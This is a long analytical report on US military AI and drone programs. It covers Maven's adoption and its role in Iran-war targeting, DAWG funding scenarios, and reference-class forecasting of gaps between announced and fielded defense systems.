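| August 2026 | About 5,500 | Marines who used it in one month | Terrill |
| September 2026 | Over 100,000 | People using it | Harper |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. Tom's Hardware reports that active users quadrupled between March 2024 and the time they passed 20,000. That implies about 5,000 users in early 2024, when Defense Daily counted only hundreds of licenses. The Marine Corps figure is the most informative because it specifies a period. An official who says that 100,000 people "use" Maven could mean that they logged in recently or only that they have accounts.

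James Mazol, the Pentagon official who gave the January and September figures, linked the growth to the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. But Palantir says the number of users had been doubling every six months for more than two years. At that rate, 50,000 users in January would have become about 126,000 by September without the war. Mazol put the September number at "over 100,000", so the war may not have sped up adoption.

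Access has grown faster than use. Until October 2026 the Marine Corps license covered only certain commands, and only on a network for secret data. Since October 1 it has covered every command, including the reserves, on unclassified, secret and top secret networks, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026), so in principle the whole service can now get accounts. The 5,500 who used Maven in a month were about 3 percent of the roughly 170,000 Marines on active duty. Most Marines have no reason to open targeting software, so that isn't a poor result, but it shows how much a count of people with access could overstate use.

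Users also do different things with Maven. The Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for situation reports with a Maven application, so some users may only be filing reports. That is a valid use, but it doesn't show whether Maven can recognize a tank.

High use is still evidence that people find the software helpful, especially if they had a choice. The operators in Somalia disconnected the first version because it didn't help them. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at CSET, said in 2026 that Maven was growing "because people like it". High use becomes weaker evidence as the alternatives disappear, because people will then log in whether they like Maven or not. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

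Training has struggled to keep up with Maven's spread. In February 2026 the Army held a week of classes for future Maven instructors. Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, told the U.S. Army that "Maven's use is being fielded so fast" that training had to come as quickly as possible. If a system counts as fielded only when the unit is trained to use it, Maven has probably been fielded to fewer units than have received it.

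### Three claims about its official status

Maven seems to have become a program of record twice. Palantir wrote in 2024 that Project Maven had moved to NGA in 2023 and become "a Program of Record called Maven" there. In a March 9, 2026, memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of the fiscal year, September 30.

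The two claims probably concern different parts of Maven. The Pentagon had decided to divide the project in 2022, although Congress held up the transfer, as Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*. NGA took the work on imagery, including the computer-vision models. CDAO, the data and AI office, paid for the licenses to Palantir's platform. So the 2023 claim probably covers NGA's part, and the 2026 memo the platform. When DefenseScoop asked about the difference for *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), neither NGA nor the Pentagon would explain it.

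The March memo gave officials nearly two dozen tasks to finish before Maven became a program of record, such as moving the platform's administration from NGA to CDAO and its contracts to an existing Army agreement. It also allowed the Pentagon's research and engineering office to change the timeline if a task would harm delivery to users, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Officials could therefore miss the September 30 deadline without violating the memo.

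No public source appears to confirm that they met the deadline. In early August, a Pentagon official would say only that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026), which suggests it was not on track to finish in the remaining eight weeks. When the Marine Corps announced its wider access in October, Vincent described Maven as still evolving into the center of the military's command-and-control plans, and the Pentagon did not immediately answer questions. The deadline is best recorded as "not confirmed", since the change could have happened without an announcement.

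Program-of-record status, which brings a budget line, affects the support Maven's users get more than it affects whether people use the software. Probasco argued that the services only start to organize training and maintenance once they see a program of record, and that this was why Maven had no formal training. She also thought Maven would not have grown as it did if it had gained the status earlier, because it succeeded with "very little structure". Feinberg also promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" in his memo, but the Pentagon's independent testing office had far fewer staff by then.

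The third claim concerns NATO, which bought its own version in the spring of 2025. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that NATO declared full operational capability on June 22, 2026, meaning that the system had met all the requirements of NATO's operational command and gained full security approval for classified networks. Staff had tested it through 2025 and in a large exercise that ended in May 2026. About fifteen months from purchase to full capability is very quick, and the milestone is firmer than the American ones because it has a date and stated criteria. But it doesn't show that the American system is equally ready, because NATO's version runs on NATO's own servers with NATO's own data and supports models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The announcement gave no detection rates.

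### The war with Iran

Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven existed. According to Terrill, defense officials put the total at more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, put it at 13,000 in 38 days.

If about 1,000 of the first 2,000 targets came on the first day, the next three days averaged about 330 each, close to the average of about 340 over the whole 38 days. The first day was therefore about three times as busy as a typical one, probably because planners had prepared many of its targets before the war. Software may well have helped them do so, but the first-day total reflects that preparation as well as Maven's speed during the fighting.

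The sustained rate of 340 a day is also far below the 5,000 that the NGA official said Maven could process. Something other than targeting software must have limited the number of strikes, so making Maven twice as fast might not have led to any more of them. Aircraft, munitions and the supply of worthwhile targets are obvious candidates for the limit.

One American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final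 decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a database wrongly lists a building as a military site, software can display the entry as recorded, and its maker can truthfully say that it worked. But a platform that combines so many sources and lets people act within minutes leaves less time for anyone to notice that one entry is old. Whether Maven showed the age of the information and whether anyone had time to look at it depended on how the system was designed and used, even if no code failed. The system's logs should help answer these questions, because they could show which record put the building on the target list, when someone last updated it, what warnings appeared, and how long the person who approved the strike spent on it.

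Error rates matter more as targeting speeds up, because the same rate produces more mistakes. At an invented error rate of 2 percent, 100 targets a day would include two mistakes, and 1,000 would include 20. The error rate would have to fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the number of mistakes from growing. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives no before-and-after error rates to support this.

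Human review is supposed to catch mistakes, but it takes time. If 20 people had to review 5,000 targets in a day, each would get 250, or just under three minutes per target in a 12-hour shift. This is only an illustration because it combines figures from different settings. But one officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe to Manson a similar rhythm of agreeing with the algorithm.

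Even a strike on the right target may achieve little. Steckler argues that Maven greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes on Iran without bringing strategic success, and compares the totals to the bombs dropped on Vietnam, an infamously poor measure of progress. It would be unfair to blame targeting software for a war's strategy, and commanders might have achieved less without it. But the total of 13,000 targets doesn't prove Maven's value. An analyst would need to know how many of those targets the United States could have struck in the same period with the older systems, and how much the additional strikes weakened Iran's ability to fight.

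### What became of the 2017 goals

| Goal in 2017 | Result |
|---|---|
| Algorithms in a war zone by the end of the year | Met in December 2017, but some of the first users disconnected them |
| Recognition of 38 classes of objects | No public accounting |
| Use with Predators and Reapers by summer 2018 | Not clear, though Maven reached over 60 sites that year |
| Less time on mundane work for analysts | Probably met for targeting staff by 2024; no published measure for video analysts |

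The first goal the team met had the clearest deadline but turned out to be the least informative. The much vaguer goal of giving people back their time came closer to describing what Maven eventually did well.

Some early advocates declared Maven a success years too early. Around the time of the first deployment, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called it a "frankly incredible success" and reported strong praise from its military users. The article was right that Maven had moved unusually fast, but the version it praised was barely usable. The project needed more than four more years, a new main contractor and a different product before it proved useful in Ukraine. Much of the benefit has come from a single map that combines data the military already had, although the advocates expected it to come mainly from algorithms that analyze video.

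The early skeptics had better evidence, since the first detector was wrong more than half the time, but they mistakenly treated it as a guide to later versions. Kraus writes that one pointed skeptic, who in 2022 took charge of the agency that had absorbed much of Maven's work, was fully convinced of the project's value within a few years. Those who expected Google's departure to cripple Maven were also wrong, because other companies were willing to do the work. The skeptics' doubts about accuracy have held up better. Nine years after the memo, the Pentagon can say how many people use Maven and how many targets it helped to strike in a day, but it has not published how many of its detections are correct.

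## Finding the causes of a gap and judging the next promise

Knowing why a program fell short helps in choosing a remedy and in predicting whether the next program will have the same trouble. In 2019 Maven needed a better product, since users had disconnected its detector, and a larger budget would probably not have solved that. Replicator's problems in 2025 included late funding, which depended on Congress passing a budget and not on the quality of the drones.

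### Where a program loses its numbers

Heron, the invented scout drone program, began with an announcement of 3,000 drones. The legislature paid for 2,000, the army ordered 1,600 and accepted 1,100, and 400 reached units that could use them. The largest drop, 1,000 drones, came before anyone signed a contract, so a lack of money looks like the main cause. But suppose the legislature had paid for all 3,000 and each later step had lost the same proportion as before:

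3,000 × (1,600 ÷ 2,000) × (1,100 ÷ 1,600) × (400 ÷ 1,100) = 600

Full funding would have given units only 200 more usable drones. Training and supporting crews for the drones the army had already accepted would have added 700. If instructors could handle only 16 companies in two years, paying for more drones would have added no usable drones. So the stage with the largest drop is a good place to start investigating, but it may not be the one to fix first.

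The common causes leave different traces:

| Cause | How it opens a gap | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Late or one-time money | Managers can't sign contracts until it arrives, and factories won't expand for an order that may not recur | Orders bunch up after a budget law passes, then stop |
| Immature technology | Engineers are still inventing the product after managers have set its delivery date | Dates slip even when money is available, and failed tests lead to redesigns |
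| Software that can't connect systems | Each system works alone, but data doesn't pass between them | Every component passes its own test while people retype data |
| Limited factory output | Orders exceed what makers and their suppliers can build | The backlog of signed orders grows while deliveries stay flat |
| A service that doesn't want the product | A central office pays for the trial, but the service would have to pay to keep it | The service's own five-year plan has no money for it |
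| Missing training and doctrine | Equipment arrives before crews, rules and repair benches | Working equipment sits in storage or comes out only for demonstrations |
| A goal set to attract attention | Officials pick a number before anyone has worked out how to reach it | No plan or estimate from before the speech supports the number |

### Reading the signs

Congress passes defense appropriations late so often that a sensible plan should assume a delay. The Pentagon began 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 under a stopgap law or a shutdown, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*. A stopgap blocks new programs and increases in production rates unless Congress writes in an exception.

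One-time money from reconciliation can avoid this problem. In DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), an official of the Golden Dome missile defense program explains that work continued under a stopgap because the program was using reconciliation money it had already obligated (legally committed to spend). But stopgaps don't renew reconciliation money, and companies are reluctant to build a factory for a single year's orders. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not bring progress on drones or munitions. The committee has a stake in this because it writes the annual bills that reconciliation bypasses, but its point about factories is reasonable.

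The committee also complained that the Pentagon had obligated only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after the law passed. By the start of October 2026, the total had reached $142 billion, or about 90 percent of the $157 billion that Congress had provided, according to Newsroom America's summary of Breaking Defense's reporting. That implies that the Pentagon obligated more than $60 billion in a few months, just before an automatic cut to whatever remained. Measured by money obligated, this would have looked like rapid progress. GAO warned in its June 2026 report on waste that the Pentagon too often measures success this way, instead of by what it delivers.

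If immature technology is causing the delay, more money won't bring the fielding date forward much. The Pentagon intended its middle tier, a streamlined route for buying weapons, to produce results within five years. In July 2026, GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies when they started. Seven of the eight current programs it examined for this problem still had technologies that needed more development. Pentagon policy doesn't clearly require programs to have mature technology before they enter this route. GAO recommended either requiring this or developing the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

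A software failure can leave finished hardware underused. In April 2026 the Space Force canceled a new ground control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years and $7 billion. The satellites are already in orbit, but without that system the military can't make full use of some of their most advanced features, a problem that counting satellite launches would not reveal.

Equipment may go unused because it is a bad product or because soldiers weren't trained to use it. The Army is putting nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets into storage. Officials told GAO that the headsets fell short of soldiers' needs, and in a 2022 test some wearers had reported headaches, nausea and eyestrain. One way to tell a bad product from poor preparation is to give the equipment to a well-trained unit with full support and see whether the unit is still using it a month later.

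Unwanted products are easiest to spot around the third year, when the central office's trial money has run out and a service has to choose between the new product and something it had planned to buy. A round number is weak evidence that a goal was set to attract attention, because careful estimates can be rounded too. At least a rough feasibility check supported Replicator's goal of "multiple thousands".

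A gap can also have several causes at once. Replicator had late funding, production problems and failed tests, so its defenders and critics can each pick the cause that suits them. For each cause, it helps to ask how many more systems would have arrived on time if that cause alone had been absent.

### Late, smaller, different or gone

On the day of a deadline, a program with 900 of its promised 3,000 drones might be heading for any of four outcomes:

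- **Delay**: the promised product is still coming in the promised quantity. The Pentagon finished the original development of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, more than a decade late.
- **Shrinkage**: less of it is coming. The Navy began modernizing seven cruisers and will finish three.
- **Substitution**: something else is taking its place. The Space Force now plans to improve the old GPS ground system that it had meant to replace.
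- **Abandonment**: work has stopped, and nothing is on the way to meet the need.

Contracts usually show which outcome is likely. If the factory is still filling the original orders, the program is probably just late. A cut in the total order means shrinkage. A termination notice means substitution if a replacement has funding, and abandonment if none does.

Programs often move from one outcome to another. The Navy planned to buy 20 Constellation-class frigates and had put six under contract. In November 2025 it canceled four of those six, and it later put the other two under review and planned a different frigate. The Army has made three separate efforts to acquire its headset since 2018 and is about to start another program under a new name. After eight years soldiers still have no headset they can use in combat, although each new start could look like substitution.

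The distinction affects how to score a program. If DAWG, which took over Replicator's work, buys larger drones than Replicator had chosen, those shouldn't count toward Replicator's 2,000, even if an admiral in the Pacific would prefer them. A fair record would state both that the original goal failed and that the military got something better.

### How often quick programs succeed

GAO puts the average delivery time for major programs at over 12 years, up from a year ago. It will probably rise again, because several programs have missed their old dates without setting new ones. But the average is a poor guide to a two-year drone program, since it includes nuclear submarines and ballistic missiles.

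The 18 in 40 figure comes from faster programs, but it counts programs that started with a known risk, some of which may still succeed. GAO's report on waste is useful for showing how programs fail, but it can't provide a success rate because the auditors picked examples that had gone wrong.

The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve is a closer match for many AI projects. The Pentagon set it up in 2021 to pay for trials of promising prototypes that several services might use. Of 23 projects it had tested, nine (39 percent) were ready to move on, which is still well short of being fielded. The other 14 weren't necessarily wasted, because one purpose of an experiment is to learn cheaply that a prototype doesn't work.

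### Why mine-resistant vehicles arrived quickly

The MRAP (mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicle), a heavy truck with a V-shaped hull that deflects blasts from below, is a well-known exception to the gap between announcement and fielding. Roadside bombs were killing American troops in Iraq, and in May 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the vehicles the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. By July 2009, about two and a half years after the first contracts, nearly 14,000 were in Iraq and Afghanistan.

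GAO explained this success to Congress in 2009. The Pentagon used proven technology and kept its requirements to a minimum. It gave contracts to nine companies instead of relying on one, and the government itself took charge of fitting radios and other equipment. Gates's order gave the program priority for scarce materials, and Congress supplied wartime money outside the regular budget. Most of the causes in the table were therefore absent or weak. The vehicles also didn't have to exchange data with many other systems to do their main job.

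One cause had delayed the program earlier. Marines in western Iraq urgently asked for 1,169 such vehicles in February 2005, but the request stalled in the Marine Corps bureaucracy. Gates later wrote that the services were reluctant to spend money on a vehicle that didn't fit their long-term plans. The program looks much slower when counted from the Marines' request, since it then took more than four years to reach the 2009 total.

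Buying quickly also caused problems. The Pentagon bought from so many makers that mechanics had to maintain many different models, and the heavy early versions did so badly on Afghan terrain that it had to buy a lighter one. Officials credited the vehicles with saving thousands of lives, but the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued in 2012 that the vehicles had reduced deaths no more than cheaper armored ones had.

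A program to buy a simple, existing drone from several makers resembles the MRAP purchase quite closely, but a program to make hundreds of drones from different makers act as a group does not, even if a budget lists both under the same heading.

### Forecasting from a reference class

People who plan a project tend to imagine its steps and add up the time each should take. This leaves out problems that nobody has thought of yet. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed starting from the results of similar past projects instead, and Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a practical method. It has four steps:

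1. Write the promise as a claim that could turn out to be false.
2. Choose a reference class, meaning a set of similar past programs, before looking up how they turned out.
3. Use the class's success rate as the first estimate.
4. Adjust the estimate for known differences, and write down the reason for each adjustment.

A forecaster can most easily skew the forecast at the second step, even without meaning to. Anyone who used only the MRAP as a comparison would always predict success, and anyone who used only the headset would always predict failure. People remember both because they were extreme. A class of ordinary programs that includes both failures and successes is more useful. If two reasonable classes give very different answers, the forecast should have a wide range.

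### DAWG's money

DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* reports that $1 billion of the request was in the base budget. The other $53.6 billion, or 98 percent, depended on a reconciliation bill that Congress hadn't written.

The 240-fold increase makes the plan sound even bigger than it was. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, the Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems across the department in 2026, and the services were to run many of the programs paid for through DAWG. The $54.6 billion is still an enormous increase over that request, at about fourfold.

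Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said reconciliation allowed more flexibility about when to commit the money and suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology. These are fair reasons for using it, but the money depended on the bill passing. In April 2026 Representative Ronny Jackson warned Hegseth about "potential gaps" in DAWG if it failed (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Pentagon’s Big Bet on Reconciliation Sparks Lawmaker Concerns*). By June senior Senate Republicans considered another reconciliation bill unlikely (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’: Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill*). If the bill failed, Hurst planned to return to Congress with a new strategy (Breaking Defense, 2026, *Here's what's at risk if the Pentagon's $350B reconciliation gambit fails*).

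As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a 2027 defense budget. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would give DAWG $1 billion, according to its *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary*. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the Senate bill, lists an "additional" $3 billion, spread across the services. It doesn't specify whether this is on top of the $1 billion request, so the Senate total could be $3 billion or $4 billion.

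The reconciliation bill's prospects were worse. In July the House passed a budget plan that left room for $60 billion for defense instead of the $350 billion the administration wanted, and the Senate put off a vote on a similar plan. The smaller bill was aimed mainly at munitions (McDougall, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*, 2026). In November the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the $350 billion version was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel, thought Congress was out of time for any such bill (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

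The government was running on a stopgap funding measure due to expire on December 11. Senator Mike Rounds expected another that would last until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). If all of DAWG's 2026 money came from regular appropriations and Congress makes no exception for it, six months of funding at that rate would be about $113 million.

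| What Congress does | DAWG's money for 2027 | Share of the request | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extends the stopgap all year, with no exception for DAWG | About $0.2 billion | Under 1% | 10% |
| Passes a regular budget near the House or Senate figure | $1 billion to $4 billion | 2% to 7% | 80% |
| Also passes a $60 billion reconciliation bill | Up to about $13 billion | Up to 24% | 8% |
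| Provides nearly the whole request | About $54.6 billion | About 100% | 2% |

The chances are judgments. The Pentagon has spent one full year under a stopgap since 2000, or about 4 percent of the time, but that year was 2025 and Congress has let some funding lapse twice in 2026, so 10 percent seems more realistic. The $13 billion is $4 billion from the regular budget plus about $9 billion from a $60 billion bill, if DAWG gets the same share of that bill as it would have had of the $350 billion one. That share is generous, given the bill's focus on munitions.

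DAWG will most likely get less than a tenth of what the Pentagon asked for, which critics can point out, but officials can reply that its budget grew at least fourfold in a year. The money will probably arrive halfway through the fiscal year. That delay matters less than it did for Replicator, because the Pentagon normally has two years to commit research funds.

### DAWG's products

It is harder to forecast what DAWG will field, because the budget request contains no promised number of drones. The request was for research money, and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney, a Pentagon planner, told reporters that such money doesn't typically buy a large lot of any one thing. Hurst called DAWG a "pathfinder" that tests companies' products and gives them feedback. A fair claim to check is therefore about projects: *a typical project that DAWG tests in fiscal 2027 will be in the hands of a trained unit by the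 end of 2028.*

The experimentation reserve is a reasonable reference class because it also tested new technology that the services would have to adopt. Its 23 projects are a small sample, so even if DAWG's projects are like them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 59 percent. The second row below is an assumption, since passing a trial doesn't mean that a unit has received the technology.

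| Step | Central estimate | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project passes its trials and is ready to move on | 39% | 22% to 59% | 9 of 23 in the experimentation reserve |
| A service then pays for it and equips a trained unit in time | 50% | 30% to 70% | Assumption |
| Both happen | About 20% | 7% to 41% | The first two rows multiplied |

The next step is to adjust the estimate for known differences. It should be higher, perhaps 35 percent, for a drone that already exists and only needs faster production. Commanders are asking for such drones, and the Pentagon's unmanned systems office has already sent over 1,300 one-way attack drones to the Middle East. The estimate should be lower, perhaps 10 percent, for software that coordinates drones from different makers, because Replicator's team found the problem much harder than expected. Repeated changes of management lower both estimates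 a little, while having more money than the reserve did raises them.

If DAWG tests 50 projects and units end up with ten useful new systems, the effort could be one of the better bargains in the defense budget, even with a 20 percent success rate. The same rate would be bad if DAWG bought all 50 in quantity before finding out which ten worked.

### A new command and a million drones

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon needs legislation from Congress and that the target date is October 1, 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt, led by DIU's director and a Navy SEAL, is preparing for the command. Hegseth also began creating military job specialties for autonomous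 warfare. If the services fill those jobs, this could do more to address the lack of training than buying more drones.

Three earlier commands make a small reference class. Africa Command became independent in October 2008, on schedule and about 20 months after its announcement. Cyber Command began work in May 2010, seven months later than ordered. President Trump ordered the creation of Space Command in December 2018. It opened the following August but didn't reach full operational capability until December 2023. So the Pentagon is fairly good at opening a command roughly on time, but takes much longer to make it fully capable.

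The new command has some support in Congress. In June a Senate committee proposed its own four-star command for unmanned systems, inspired partly by Ukraine's drone force (Defense One, 2026). But the new command's start-up money was to come from the same doubtful reconciliation bill, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026). A reasonable estimate is a 65 percent chance, with a range of 50 to 80, that some form of the command exists by the target date, and about a 15 percent chance that it also has its own budget, most of its staff and the promised authorities. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo with nearer deadlines. Missing those would be a reason to lower both estimates.

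The Army's target is much easier to count. In November 2025 Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Reuters that the Army aimed to buy at least a million drones within two to three years. It was then buying about 50,000 a year. If it bought 50,000 in the first of three years and then quadrupled its purchases each year, it would just get there:

50,000 + 200,000 + 800,000 = 1,050,000

Tripling them each year would produce 650,000, and doubling them would produce 350,000. But the result depends heavily on the first year. If the Army managed 100,000 then, tripling would be enough to reach 1.3 million.

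Factory output looks like a tighter limit than money to buy the drones. A million small attack drones would cost $2.3 billion at the $2,300 each that the Pentagon hopes to pay in the later rounds of Drone Dominance. Driscoll wanted American suppliers for motors, batteries, sensors and circuit boards, many of which now come from China. Drone Dominance aims for somewhat more than 300,000 drones, so even if the Army got all of them, it would need several hundred thousand more from elsewhere to reach a million.

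The Army has perhaps a 15 percent chance of buying a million drones by November 2028, with a range of 5 to 30 percent. It seems most likely to buy between 250,000 and 700,000. Driscoll wants soldiers to treat these drones as ammunition, so the Army could reasonably count a stockpiled drone as fielded if enough trained operators were ready to use it. The number of trained operators is therefore worth tracking as closely as the number of drones.

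### The case for ambitious targets

Scoring programs only by the percentage of the goal they reach rewards officials for promising little. If the Army ended up with 500,000 drones, it would have missed its target by half, but it would still have 350,000 more than an army that promised 150,000 and delivered them all.

Ambitious public targets may also affect the outcome. They give managers a reason to overrule objections, as Replicator's target did when its staff chose the first systems in under four months. They can also lead a company to expand its factory before it has a contract. In May 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year, when American factories were building a small fraction of that. They built about 48,000 in 1942 and 86,000 in 1943.

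In the aircraft example, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor after Roosevelt announced his target, and the war brought nearly unlimited money and demand. Factories might have reached the same output without the target. Better evidence of a target's effect would show that people acted on it before the money or the emergency arrived. For example, a supplier's board minutes might show that it approved a new production line because of the announcement. Comparing programs with similar budgets and technology but different targets would also help. If the programs with ambitious targets regularly fielded more, that would be strong evidence for setting such targets, even if those programs missed them more often.

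An assessment would also have to account for what the target displaced, because a larger drone fleet is not much of a success if the Army bought it instead of something it needed more. When reconciliation looked likely to fail, members of Congress faced a choice between low-cost drones and more advanced weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*.

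An ambitious production target seems safer than an ambitious plan to invent something new. The MRAP program set out to build many vehicles of a kind that already worked. The Navy, by contrast, committed more than $3.4 billion to six frigates before it had finished their basic design. GAO found that leading companies wait to make their largest investments until they have a proven design for a first usable version, and that they review each product's prospects at least every six months.

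The Army could follow that practice and still keep its goal of a million drones. It could order 20,000 drones of each promising type, let units wear them out, and spend the rest of the money on the types that soldiers ask for again.

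## How a gap misleads the force that made the announcement

Missing an ambitious target does limited harm if a force's own planners know how far short it fell. Often they don't, because the announced number is already in plans and budgets that nobody goes back to correct. The force then makes decisions based on equipment it doesn't have.

### How a promise gets into the plan

Suppose that Heron, the invented program for 3,000 scout drones, is now a year past its deadline. Units have 600 of the drones, up from 400. On a typical day 30 percent of those are broken or waiting for parts, so 70 percent are available:

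600 × 0.70 = 420

The army's war plan still assumes 3,000, about seven times as many, although nobody has lied.

The planners had good reason to include Heron early, because a plan for a war three years away should include the equipment that will exist by then, and the announced number was the best figure they had. The army then ran a war game to test the plan. The umpires gave the players 3,000 drones that worked as advertised, and the players won. Officers began citing the game as evidence that Heron would be decisive, although it had shown only that 3,000 working drones would be useful.

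Next, the army retired 100 scout helicopters to free up crews and money. If each helicopter could search as much ground as ten drones, the army gave up the equivalent of 1,000 drones and expected 3,000 in return. On paper its ability to scout has tripled, but it has actually fallen by 58 percent. If the army had kept the helicopters, the delay would have left it no weaker than before.

A demonstration might have exposed the problem, but the organizers picked a clear day and their best crew. Ten drones found ten trucks, and the summary that reached headquarters called the system "proven".

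Routine reports didn't correct this impression either. One company commander has 25 drones, of which 11 can fly. On its form, the battalion asks only whether the company has received its equipment, so the commander answers yes. The brigade adds up those answers and marks itself green on a chart. At headquarters, a general sees that every brigade due to have Heron by now is green. Each officer answered the question from the next level up, but the company's report had already left out the 14 drones that can't fly.

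Even a cautious planner can overestimate how many drones are available. Someone who knows that 30 percent of drones are usually unavailable might reduce 3,000 to 2,100. That is still five times the real number, because most of the drones never reached a unit.

Secrecy makes such errors last longer. If the army classifies the number of fielded drones, a planner without the right clearance has only the public figure of 3,000, and legislators can't easily challenge it. Replicator's delivery count and independent evaluation, for example, are unpublished. Even when it is sensible to hide a shortfall from an enemy, the people who write the war plan need to know about it.

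### Future Combat Systems

The US Army made several of these mistakes in Future Combat Systems (FCS), the largest acquisition program it had ever planned. The Army wanted to equip whole brigades with 18 new kinds of system, including crewed vehicles, drones, ground robots and sensors, joined by a wireless network. The research institute RAND later investigated the program at the Army's request, in *Lessons from the Army Future Combat Systems Program* (2012).

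The network was supposed to provide much of the protection that armor usually gives. FCS vehicles were to weigh less than 20 tons, under a third as much as an M1 Abrams tank, so that a C-130 transport plane could carry them. Their crews would survive by finding the enemy first and firing from a distance.

Many of these ideas came from war games that the Army began in 1997 and set in roughly 2015 to 2025. Early games gave each large brigade several hundred transport aircraft that could take off vertically and cross oceans, though no such aircraft existed. As the planned vehicles grew heavier, the concept came to require an aircraft that could lift about 30 tons vertically, while the Marines' V-22 could lift 5. The games were meant to raise issues for study, but RAND found that their sponsors were sometimes tempted to claim that the games had validated the concepts. The imaginary aircraft also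 affected the design of real vehicles, because the Army used the C-130's limits as a stand-in for those of the aircraft it hoped to have later.

In October 1999 Gen. Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, announced that the Army would become able to put a brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours. The Army dropped that objective in January 2005, after it had shaped many other requirements. The Army also initially called its new Stryker brigades "interim" because it assumed they would serve until Future Combat Systems (FCS) arrived. Program officials complained to RAND that a "propaganda campaign" had promised more than they could deliver and made it hard to back away from those promises.

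At a House hearing in March 2005, the Army's acquisition chief, Claude Bolton, testified that FCS was meeting its cost, schedule and performance requirements perfectly. He relied on the Army's earned value system, which compares the work completed with the work planned. Paul Francis of GAO told the same hearing that there wasn't enough knowledge to say whether FCS was "doable". The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because a team can finish every task on its list without learning whether the network will work.

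The contract encouraged this way of measuring progress because it tied performance fees to completing program events rather than to how well the product worked. Information about problems also didn't pass easily between programs. FCS depended on two separate communications programs, whose managers worried that outsiders would hear about technical problems. For several years, engineers in those programs couldn't talk freely to the FCS engineers who needed their radios.

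In 2003 the Army expected a first operational capability in December 2010. By 2007 it expected one in August 2015, still more than seven years away.

Defense Secretary Robert Gates recommended canceling the vehicles in April 2009, and the Pentagon formally ended FCS that June, after spending about $14 billion. Gates argued that vehicles relying on information to make up for thin armor did not reflect the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan. RAND also concluded that no achievable level of battlefield intelligence could replace physical protection.

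The Army moved seven of the technologies into a smaller program for infantry brigades, including a small drone, a ground robot and a kit for connecting vehicles to the network. Only a few were still in development when RAND published its study. The National Interest's *This Failed Combat Program Is Still Transforming the U.S. Army* argues that the broader FCS concept of a networked force still influences how the military thinks about connecting its units, and JADC2 has much the same aim.

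### Whether the Pentagon can count its own AI

The Pentagon needs a reliable count of its AI work to correct an inflated picture of it, and has struggled to produce one. GAO's 2022 audit of the department's AI strategy and inventory made seven recommendations, six of which GAO has since closed. One of the six called for a roadmap for completing the inventory, which then left out classified work. GAO closed that recommendation after seeing a roadmap the Pentagon had prepared for the White House budget office, so the closure shows that the Pentagon had a plan to complete the inventory, but not that it has done so.

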